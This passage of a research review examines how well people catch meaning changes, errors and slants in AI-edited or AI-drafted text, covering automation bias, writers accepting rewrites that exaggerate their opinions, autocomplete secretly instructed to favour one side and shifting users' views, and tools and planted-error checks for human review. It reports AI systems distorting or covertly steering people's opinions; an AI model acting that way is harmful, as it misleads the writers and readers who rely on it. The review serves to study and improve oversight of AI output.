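Doctors and students who receive advice still have to produce their own answer. The 2,784 online workers in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had a task more like approving an edit. They saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of errors that language models make.

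| Type of error | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for which figures count | 31% |

People could find the first two types of error by matching the figure to the table. To find the third, they had to understand what the figure meant, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Judging whether a changed word has also changed a claim is probably more like finding the third type.

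Workers with a more favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Half the workers could win a bonus for accuracy, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%, so this result is weak evidence about people with a lot at stake.

Some results do not fit a simple account of complacency. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the other seven. Three suggestions may be too few for workers to judge how reliable a system is. The workers also had no other task competing for their attention, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency under that condition either. Errors were also common, with more than half of the remaining suggestions wrong.

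Beck and colleagues also required some workers to type in the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as an example of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject suggestions, but no worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

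### Distrust and over-correction

People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 demographically similar members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. Participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

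These rates are far below the 48% that Jones and colleagues found. One likely reason is that their model could argue for its position in conversation, which they found much more persuasive than a static hint. AI edits usually come without an argument, but they stay in the text unless the writer removes them.

Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as serious as accepting an error. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

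Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This is hard to reconcile with evidence that experts are prone to automation bias, unless the same people do both in different circumstances. Confidence may be part of the explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, which found that people are more likely to rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. An experienced columnist might therefore reject good edits, while someone writing in a second language might accept bad ones.

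The workers in the greenhouse gas experiment made both kinds of mistake. For one table, the suggested figure was correct, but recognising this required specialist knowledge of how companies report emissions from the energy they buy. Only 21% of the workers judged it correctly, so most rejected an accurate figure. Rejecting a good edit usually does a writer less harm because the original wording comes back, but this doesn't help if the original contained the error.

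## Experiments on people reviewing AI drafts and rewrites

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how well people review AI edits. Such a test would look much like the witness experiments by Sagana and colleagues. People would write a text, and an AI system would rewrite it. Researchers would plant known changes of position, tone or certainty among the harmless edits, then count how many of these changes the writers caught and how many harmless edits they wrongly flagged.

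None of the closest experiments directly tests whether people notice subtle meaning changes when AI edits their own writing. In some, people edit an AI text until they are happy with it, and researchers measure how it still differs from those people's own writing but don't ask what they noticed. In others, researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, but the errors are factual mistakes in text the reviewers didn't write.

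### Writers who approve a stronger opinion

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, came closest to testing ordinary AI editing. They asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on political propositions, such as whether the country should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each of three propositions, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, either by following an instruction to "rewrite" or "improve" the writer's paragraph or by working from only the list of reasons or the rating. The writers then had to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion.

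The writers changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of their changes were small. The rate stayed below 30% even when the chatbot was given only the proposition and a number, and so had to supply every reason itself. When asked which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion, the writers chose the AI version 63% of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

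A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. They judged the writers of the AI versions to be more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (by 7.8), more optimistic (by 9.6) and less angry (by 3.7). The AI versions included the writers' edits, and the figures leave out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph. The results therefore describe text that the writers had checked and would probably have been willing to send.

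The distortion was smaller when the chatbot had a full paragraph to work from. Across 20 scales, the average rating moved by 4.8 points when the chatbot was asked to rewrite the paragraph and by 6.0 when it was asked to improve it, compared with 10.5 when it had only the rating.

Writers who originally sounded unsure gained the most perceived confidence. Those near the bottom of the confidence range seemed 18.3 points more confident in the AI version, while those near the top gained only 2.6. Part of this gap is probably regression to the mean, because only about ten readers rated each paragraph and some low scores would have been due to chance. But the gap also fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that language models turn mild opinions into strong ones.

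These results don't show how often writers miss a change in meaning. The 4.5-point difference is an average over thousands of paragraphs, and a careful writer might be unable to see it in any one of them. Writers may also have noticed the stronger tone and accepted it because they liked the rest. They didn't welcome it in principle. When Röttger and colleagues asked how acceptable various distortions would be, seeming more extreme got an average score of 35, compared with 81 for seeming clearer.

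To test whether writers didn't know about the problem, the researchers showed a warning to some of another 669 writers. Those who saw it had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a version. One warning stated that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". It had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept distorted text.

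That conclusion is probably too strong. The warning described what AI tends to do but did not identify specific sentences, so a writer could believe it, read the paragraph and find nothing that seemed extreme. The experiment is good evidence that knowing AI can distort an opinion does not change writers' behaviour, but it does not show whether they noticed that AI had distorted theirs.

Another experiment by the same team, with 769 new writers, gives better evidence that writers accept some distortion in exchange for qualities they like. The researchers had the chatbot generate several paragraphs and used a program to pick the one it predicted would distort the writer's stance least. This cut the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less confident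 and less clear than the usual AI paragraphs did, which seems to be why writers preferred them less often. Simply instructing the chatbot to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect.

Writers can also benefit from a distortion they haven't noticed, which gives them little reason to check the edited text. In a game with real money, readers entrusted about 2.5p more, out of 20p, to the writer of a heavily distorted AI paragraph than to the writer of a human one. For lightly distorted paragraphs, the difference was only 0.6p. Only the heavily distorted paragraphs were more persuasive than the human ones.

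The participants were writing for a survey, and people might edit more carefully when a letter carries their name.

### Text that still sounds like the model

Tone and style are harder for writers to check than a stated opinion because they have no list of them to compare with the text. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, by Baumler and colleagues at the University of Maryland, tested this with post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of writing from scratch. The 81 participants chose tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote two texts alone. For four others, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini a list of details, then spent at least two minutes editing its draft to sound like themselves.

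The researchers measured style with an embedding model designed to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts closer to each participant's unassisted writing and further from the AI's style, but the finished texts were still much closer to the AI's style than to the participant's. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the unassisted writing of the person who had edited them.

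The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the measurements, at 0.24.

Participants rated the unedited drafts as less like themselves, so they had noticed some difference. They also removed some well-known signs of AI writing, such as em dashes. The researchers suggest that people may look for a few such signs and overlook less obvious patterns throughout the text. This would explain why the edited drafts remained similar, since everyone would have left in the same patterns.

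Another possibility is that the embedding model measures things that writers don't care about. A person may reasonably feel that their wedding vows are their own if the jokes and endearments are right, even if they would normally use commas differently. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the participants because the texts they wrote alone were for different tasks, and someone's apology may not sound much like their wedding vows even without AI.

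The heavy AI users studied by Abdulhai and colleagues did notice a loss of their own voice. Unlike them, the Maryland participants had to supply the details and work on the draft, which may have made even the parts they hadn't touched feel like theirs.

### Slanted suggestions

Researchers have asked people more directly whether they noticed a shift in position, but in studies of AI suggestions, not rewrites. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people in the United States write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it was good for society.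 An assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

Afterwards, participants said whether they agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted. More than half of the second group still agreed. People are evidently better at spotting a slant that goes against them, so they may be more likely to notice an AI edit that reverses their argument than one that strengthens it, as happened to the student whose essay in favour of self-driving cars came back more confidently in favour.

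These percentages are only a rough substitute for hit rates. The question combines two qualities, so a person who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible could have answered either way. Participants also answered after finishing, so they might have forgotten an earlier suspicion.

Most participants didn't accept everything the assistant offered. They wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and took only 11.5% whole from its suggestions. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted more than posts by people who took four to six minutes (0.38 versus 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1). Participants chose their own pace, so this doesn't show that making people slow down would halve the effect.

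The assistant also seemed to change participants' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Jakesch and colleagues asked about participants' earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant could already have influenced their answers.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues removed that weakness in two later experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone. The roughly 30% of participants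 who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Reading the same arguments in a list had a weaker effect. In the second, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, and people again moved towards the assistant's side.

Three-quarters of the people who received slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

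In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before the task and others afterwards. They expected a warning to help, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Naaman is referring to the shift in participants' opinions, not whether they noticed the bias. A warned participant might have recognised the slant in every suggestion and still found some of the arguments convincing.

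The results complicate the idea that reviewing a text means comparing it with what its author meant. If the AI's wording changes the author's mind, the text may match their opinion when they approve it, even though it did not match the opinion they held before they read it. This may have happened to some of the people who told Röttger and colleagues that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better. They would have been answering honestly, and reviewing more carefully would not have led them to object. But half a point on a five-point scale is a modest shift, and nobody knows how long it lasts. A shift of that size could not stop most people from noticing a complete reversal of their opinion.

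### Confident wording

Removing a hedge makes a text sound more certain and may also make its errors harder to find. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. They told the models to write assertively in some cases and cautiously in others. Online workers then marked each text for several kinds of error, including factual errors and "inconsistency", where the text misrepresents information in the request. In a summary, an inconsistency is often a meaning change.

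The researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the real error rates. The workers reported too few factual errors and inconsistencies overall, and the shortfall was larger when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious text.

Confident wording therefore seems to raise the threshold for reporting an error, and hesitant wording to lower it. But overall error rates can't show whether confident wording also reduced the workers' sensitivity to errors. The models are now outdated, but the finding is about readers, and there is no obvious reason to think they have become less susceptible.

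A different group of workers scored the texts for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the scores much less than a refusal to answer did, and more assertive texts scored higher (correlation 0.68). Similarly, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes people who gave chatbot answers mostly positive scores even when the content was biased, contradictory or outdated, and who became less likely to check details once an answer felt useful.

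*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared medical notes that AI drafted from the conversation in a consultation with the versions that clinicians at University of California Health signed. Across 62,811 sections of notes, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381 when they replaced wording. Their most common hedge substitution was changing "likely" to "possibly".

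Much of the increase in hedges came from the new wording being longer, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that reviewers restore caution that an AI draft has left out. The new wording averaged 5.45 words per section, compared with 3.8 for the wording it replaced, and hedges rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. Longer text would also tend to score as less certain, because the list of hedges that Zhou and colleagues used contained 386 terms that express uncertainty and only 46 that express certainty.

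The substitutions show that some clinicians notice and correct a single word that overstates a diagnosis. How often they miss such words is unknown because the researchers compared the notes with the drafts, not with what was said in the consulting room.

### Errors that researchers planted

Biro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, published in npj Digital Medicine, comes closest to giving a true miss rate. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists as a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

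PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four AI drafts that contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and only five caught the diabetic emergency.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per message must have changed something else and left the error in. A record that a reviewer edited a draft is therefore weak evidence that they checked it, let alone that they found the error.

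In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. This fits the research on automation complacency, but the experiment had no group that saw mostly faulty drafts, so it can't confirm the explanation.

Most of the doctors missed even a misspelled drug name, which took no medical judgement to find. The workers in the greenhouse gas experiment caught most mistyped numbers, but they had a table to check against, while the doctors had no correct reply to compare with the draft.

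With only 20 doctors, the estimates are imprecise. A miss rate of 65% for one message is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 82%. The consultations were also imaginary, and a doctor answering a real parent might be more alert to a sick child but would also have other patients waiting.

Other evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who was at the consultation can often recognise a misheard word, which may well make no sense in its sentence. But the review notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Deleted hedges are omissions, as were two of the four errors in the doctors' messages, which failed to mention an emergency.

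Reviewers may also catch an error and approve the text regardless, if the rest of it is good. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined this in collections of AI-related test data in which people had labelled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence scores 1 when the source supports it and 0 when it doesn't, the label should follow the minimum:

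strict label = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A reviewer who goes by overall impression acts more as if they were averaging the sentence scores. If a sound sentence scores 1 and a false one scores 0, a summary with two sound sentences and one false one has a minimum of 0 but a mean of 0.67, which may seem good enough to pass.

Zhang and colleagues had five language models score every sentence, then tested which formula better matched the human labels. The mean matched better for all five models on two of the four collections, but for only three of the five on the other two, where the pattern is weak. To check whether the models were flagging correct sentences, a person reread some of the summaries that humans had passed but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Most of those sentences were wrong; some were overstatements, and others attributed a statement to the wrong source.

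In one collection, 40% of the approved summaries contained a sentence that all five models rejected, and the rereading confirmed 22 of 28 such sentences as errors, so roughly three in ten approved summaries may have contained an error. In another collection, all five models rejected only 2% of the approved summaries. These figures measure the share of approved summaries that contained an error, not the share of errors that reviewers missed. The two can be very different. If nearly every summary were faulty, the few that an excellent reviewer missed could still make up a large share of those approved.

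A reviewer who judged an AI edit by averaging across its sentences would approve a letter with 11 correct sentences out of 12. Averaging may be a sensible way to judge a student's essay, but one altered clause in a contract can harm the person who signs it, even if every other clause is correct.

### Reviewers who have only the edited text

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers did little better than chance at judging whether AI had altered a post. They were no more likely to suspect posts that AI had changed more, as measured by embeddings. However, they suspected posts edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than those edited by a small Gemma model.

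Telling a model to avoid sounding like AI backfired. Readers flagged 44.6% of the resulting posts, compared with 38.7% of the posts that a model had simply refined. They seem to have been responding to a familiar style, which is very little evidence of whether the meaning has changed. The researchers also note that they had asked participants to look for AI, and that people scrolling through a real feed would probably notice less.

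*Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text* (Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) tested whether edits preserved meaning separately from whether they looked machine-made. The study applied six kinds of automatic editing to sentences from Reddit and scientific abstracts. Six judges, who worked in AI research, compared pairs of edited sentences and chose the one that better preserved the original meaning. In a second task, they chose the sentence that seemed more machine-edited, and sometimes one of the pair was the unedited original.

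One editing program replaced letters with lookalikes, such as a zero for a capital O. It preserved meaning better than the others, but the judges almost never mistook its output for the original. Translating a sentence into Portuguese and back preserved meaning less well, but the judges mistook the result for the human version in 21% of the comparisons from scientific abstracts and 10% of those from Reddit. The programs were primitive by current standards, and people would surely make this mistake more often with a modern language model.

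Looking for machine text is a poor way to find meaning changes, as an example from Merkhofer and colleagues shows. Swapping two digits in a scientific measurement can destroy its meaning without leaving any sign, while printing an abstract in random capitals would make everyone suspicious but leave its meaning intact.

### How the results compare

The studies differ in both what they counted and what they found. The table gives each study's hit or miss rate, or the nearest result if there isn't one.

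| Study | Reviewers | Kind of change | What they could compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | Planted errors and omissions in replies | The patient's message | Missed about 67% |
| Röttger and colleagues | 1,501 writers | More extreme and confident opinions | A paragraph they had just written | Left 77% of AI versions unedited; no miss rate |
| *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* | 81 writers | The model's style | Their own list of details | Judged edited drafts as much their own as unassisted writing; no miss rate |
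| Jakesch and colleagues | About 1,000 writers with an assistant | Slanted suggestions | Their own opinion | 10% noticed if they agreed with the slant, 30% if not |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writers with an assistant, among 2,582 participants | Slanted suggestions | Their own opinion | About 75% called them balanced |
| Hosking and colleagues | Online workers | Factual errors and inconsistencies | The request | Reported too few, especially in assertive text; no miss rate |
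| Zhang and colleagues | People who labelled summaries | Unsupported sentences | The source document | Models unanimously faulted 2–40% of approved summaries; no miss rate |
| *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* | Readers | Any AI alteration | Nothing | Near chance |
| Merkhofer and colleagues | Six AI researchers | Translation into Portuguese and back | The original, unlabelled | Mistook the edit for the original in 10–21% of pairs |

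The doctors' miss rate of two-thirds shouldn't be applied to a writer who checks an edited email, because the doctors were checking replies they hadn't written. The students who soon reread their own witness statements did much better, but they had an interviewer's questions to guide them. A writer checking an AI edit is somewhere between the two groups, because they wrote the draft but have nobody to point out the sentence that matters.

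Accepting a draft also means different things in different studies. In Wu's experiment, people defended AI responses they had rejected, which suggests they lost track of their own judgment. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers could choose either version and often liked the stronger one. An experiment with planted changes could distinguish these cases by asking writers to mark every sentence that no longer expressed what they meant, and only then asking whether they wanted to change it.

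## Tests of ways to make changes easier to notice

Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI exaggerates opinions, but the warning did not point to any particular sentence. Researchers have tested several more specific aids, though mostly on factual errors or images, so the results do not apply directly to subtle changes in meaning such as a deleted "perhaps".

### Marked changes

A program that marks changes first has to work out which words in the edit correspond to which words in the original. A common method looks for the smallest number of steps that turns one text into the other, where each step inserts, deletes or replaces a word. This number is called the Levenshtein distance. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the edit, then

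D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + m }

where m is 0 if the two latest words are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a word, to insert one, and to keep or replace one. The program works up from the shortest stretches to the full texts, then retraces the cheapest route and colours the words that changed.

Marking the changes works very well for a light edit. Changing "The new rota may have reduced absences" to "The new rota reduced absences" takes two deletions, so the program strikes out "may have" and leaves the rest unmarked. The reviewer can see the deleted hedge without having to remember it from the original.

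Now suppose the edit is "Absences have fallen thanks to the new rota". It drops the same hedge, "may", but the shortest set of edits replaces all seven original words and adds an eighth. The program therefore colours the whole sentence and gives "may" no more emphasis than "the".

AI rewrites are often closer to the second case. *ARB* (2026), a dataset of human texts and their AI rewrites, reports an average edit distance of 0.60, where 0 means the texts are identical. The average similarity in meaning, measured with embeddings, was 0.89, so most of the marks on such a rewrite would probably point to harmless rewording. *Diff visualizations*, a set of design notes from the research lab Ink & Switch, describes replaced text as "noisy" when the display strikes out the old words. *DxHF* (2025) cites evidence that people read better when a display highlights fewer words.

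Microsoft Word can compare documents by character or by word, but neither setting accounts for meaning. Lan and colleagues describe a method that matches phrases with similar meanings before marking what was added, deleted or substituted. This should reduce clutter in the comparison if the program matches the right phrases.

There seems to be no published experiment that compares how many meaning changes people catch with tracked changes on and off. The closest evidence is users' comments in a study of *TreeWriter* (2026), an AI writing tool that highlights its changes. One participant said the highlighting made editing faster and easier, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the tool asked them to confirm each change.

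### InkSync

In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), Laban, Vig and colleagues tested a more elaborate editor, InkSync. When a user asks for changes, InkSync's language model, GPT-4, returns a list of small edits instead of a new draft. Each edit appears in the document with its inserted and deleted words marked, and the user can accept or dismiss it.

The language model also labels whether each edit adds new information. If an edit does, InkSync shows a warning and a "Verify" button, which produces search queries for checking the claim. Later, the author or someone else can open an audit view that highlights all the surviving AI text and review that text again. In a sample of 200 edits, the labels matched a human's judgment 97.5% of the time.

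The main test involved 35 people, mostly professionals in the United States, who customised emails for a fictional travel agency. They had about five minutes for each email. The researchers secretly told the model to include subtle factual errors in every other reply, and chose destinations participants were unlikely to know well, such as Madagascar.

Participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails without warnings or the Verify button, and 43.5% with both. When another participant then audited the email, the two people together caught 73%. This implies that the auditors caught about half of the errors the first person had let through.

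In a study by Laban and colleagues, people accepted 76.6% of inaccurate edits without verification warnings and 56.5% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. Laban and colleagues report a 44% reduction, but that figure is the share of inaccurate edits people rejected when they had warnings. Practice may explain part of the reduction, because people apparently always did the task without warnings first.

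People did about two extra checks per email, averaging 44 seconds each, which took roughly a minute and a half of the five minutes. The warnings may also have led people to reject accurate edits, but the researchers don't report how many they dismissed.

Both conditions marked each edit individually, but without the warnings people still accepted about three-quarters of the errors. The marks showed where the text had changed but not whether the new text was true. Authors checking whether an edit kept their meaning are in a better position, because they know what they meant and don't have to look it up.

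But the warning would probably miss many of the changes that matter most to them. The model had instructions not to count a rephrasing of an existing fact as new information, and neither deleting "may" nor swapping "perks" and "cons" adds a new fact. An editor designed to protect meaning would need a different label, such as "this edit makes a claim more certain".

In an earlier test with 52 people, Laban and colleagues compared marked edits with an ordinary chatbot whose suggestions users had to copy across by hand. People edited faster with the marked edits, but their finished emails were not significantly better. The scores covered errors, informality and personal touches, but not whether anyone had noticed a change of meaning.

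### Comparing claims automatically

The simplest way to look for lost hedges is to search both versions for words on a list. This fails when a word's meaning depends on the words around it. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) examined 547 sentences that a word list had classed as highly certain because of words such as "never" or "absolutely". A language model classed 41% of them as hedged or neutral. One contained the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", which expresses doubt even though the list treated several of its words as signs of certainty.

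A language model can instead compare the claims in the original and the revision. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, used this method on AI revisions of paragraphs from computer science papers. A model first listed the claims in the original. It then read the revision and marked each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. A reviewer could use these labels to go straight to the claims that had changed.

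The list would need to cover weakened claims as well as strengthened ones. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, it softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 8%. In a related test where models reviewed their own work, a claim that a network had "better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". Requests to polish the text produced almost no retractions.

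It is unclear how accurate these lists are. Two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions, 46 of which the model had marked as retracted. The students agreed that 48 of the 58 had changed, so at least 36 of the 46 marked claims had changed. But they agreed that only 18 of the changes were retractions. The model seems to have been fairly good at finding changed claims but worse at judging how much they had changed. The students didn't look for changes the model had missed, so their check gives little evidence of what share of all changes the model catches.

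Liao and colleagues did measure hit and false-alarm rates for a related task. They planted sentences in the original paragraphs and had a model label each sentence. The model caught 97% of the planted sentences that added unsupported doubts or qualifications, and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. That is a d′ of about 3.5, compared with 1.5 for the invented reviewer described earlier. However, a "may" that disappears from a reworded sentence is much harder to find than these planted sentences, which were entirely new, often used stock phrases such as "does not by itself establish", and appeared in paragraphs that were otherwise unchanged.

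Models are particularly bad at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. The researchers prepared pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and counted how often a model gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen in 50% of pairs by guessing. Depending on the instructions, the models did so in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission.

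Rewording the instructions barely helped. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper version flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions distinguished the two kinds of note about equally well (d′ of about 1.2), so the second probably caught more omissions because it had a lower threshold for flagging a note. Neither could reliably detect an omission when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere.

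*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models both the original document and a copy with parts deleted, but they often failed to identify what was missing. They did worse when there were fewer deletions, which suggests that a model may miss a single deleted hedge. They did much better when a placeholder marked each deletion.

An ordinary comparison program could supply those placeholders. In a lightly edited text, it finds every deleted word, and a language model could then judge which deletions matter. This seems safer than asking a model to do the whole comparison. When models compared computer code for *BDiff* (2025), their output included many changes that didn't exist, and human raters gave it low scores. In a heavily rewritten text, though, the program would put placeholders nearly everywhere.

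Even a perfect tool would need a definition of what counts as a change. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had four researchers judge whether AI rewrites of scientific claims kept the original meaning. The researchers judged that 82% did, but they often disagreed about which ones did not. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25, partly because it tends to be low when most answers are the same. If all four flagged claims at the same rate, this kappa implies that when one flagged a claim, another would also flag it only about 39% of the time.

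Researchers have built interfaces in which a model compares texts and a person judges the results. *Semantic Commit* (2025), for example, highlights possible conflicts in meaning, colour-coded by severity, for a person to check. InkSync is still the closest thing to a test of whether such help raises people's hit rates on edited text.

The benefit depends on whether people keep reading the passages that the tool does not flag. If a tool catches 37% of meaning changes and a reviewer independently catches 60%, together they catch 75%. If the reviewer starts to rely on the tool and catches only 40%, the total falls to 62%, barely more than the 60% the reviewer would catch without it. This is a realistic danger, since the students with the spelling checker left in more of the errors it did not flag. The tool's verdicts may also be easy to sway, like those of the AI judges that accepted a false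 account of their own choice.

### Judging before seeing the edit

Authors might notice more changes if they wrote down their main claims and how sure they are of each one before seeing the AI's version, then checked the edit against that list. The list would be more precise than their memory of the draft, and this would take only a few minutes.

No study seems to have directly tested ways to make meaning changes in AI edits easier to notice, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, writers set out their opinions before seeing the AI version, and still usually left it unedited. But nobody asked them to compare the AI version with their stated opinions point by point, which should help most.

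Studies of paired inspectors offer a rough parallel, because the second inspector can work with or without the first one's results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search blurry images for a rare letter E among similar shapes. Second inspectors who saw marks supposedly made by a first inspector spent less time searching than first inspectors did, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms.

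Cymek also describes a 1997 experiment in which people checked documents for errors. When a highly reliable person had already checked the document, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first checker was less reliable. An AI system that usually edits well is more like the reliable first checker, so reviewers may do better if they form their own view first.

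### Planted errors

Airports test whether screeners are paying attention with threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require airports to use the system, which also identifies screeners who miss too many threats.

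An AI editor could test reviewers by planting errors, such as a reversed claim or a deleted hedge, and restoring the text after the review. Some software for drafting police reports already plants errors. A reviewer who reads properly and catches 60% of planted changes will miss all three out of three about 6% of the time, and all five out of five about 1% of the time. Someone who approves everything unread will miss them all. Five planted changes are therefore enough to identify most reviewers who aren't reading.

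Ten planted changes are too few to measure how well a reviewer notices changes. A reviewer whose true hit rate is 60% would catch anywhere from four to eight of them about 90% of the time. Planted changes also need to be realistic, because reviewers will look better than they are if the planted changes are easier to notice than the AI's real ones. A similar problem arises in airport security, where fake threats are projected into X-ray images of baggage. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of these images contain visible flaws, which could make the system less effective.

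Planted targets can also improve detection, which matters if real meaning changes are so rare that people stop looking. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T among L shapes in 250 images, only 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 more images, all containing a T, and showed students the answer after each of these.

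The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added these images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Adding a block of 50 images in the middle of the task, half of them with a T, produced a similar gain. Across the two methods, students took about 8% longer to decide that an image contained no target, and they also had 20% more images to search.

But the benefit was narrow. When students searched for both T and O, the planted images mostly helped them find whichever letter appeared in those images more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes but did not make them search more items. If text works the same way, practice at spotting reversed arguments may do little to help reviewers notice missing hedges. An editing tool would then have to plant the kinds of change its own model tends to make.

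### A second reviewer

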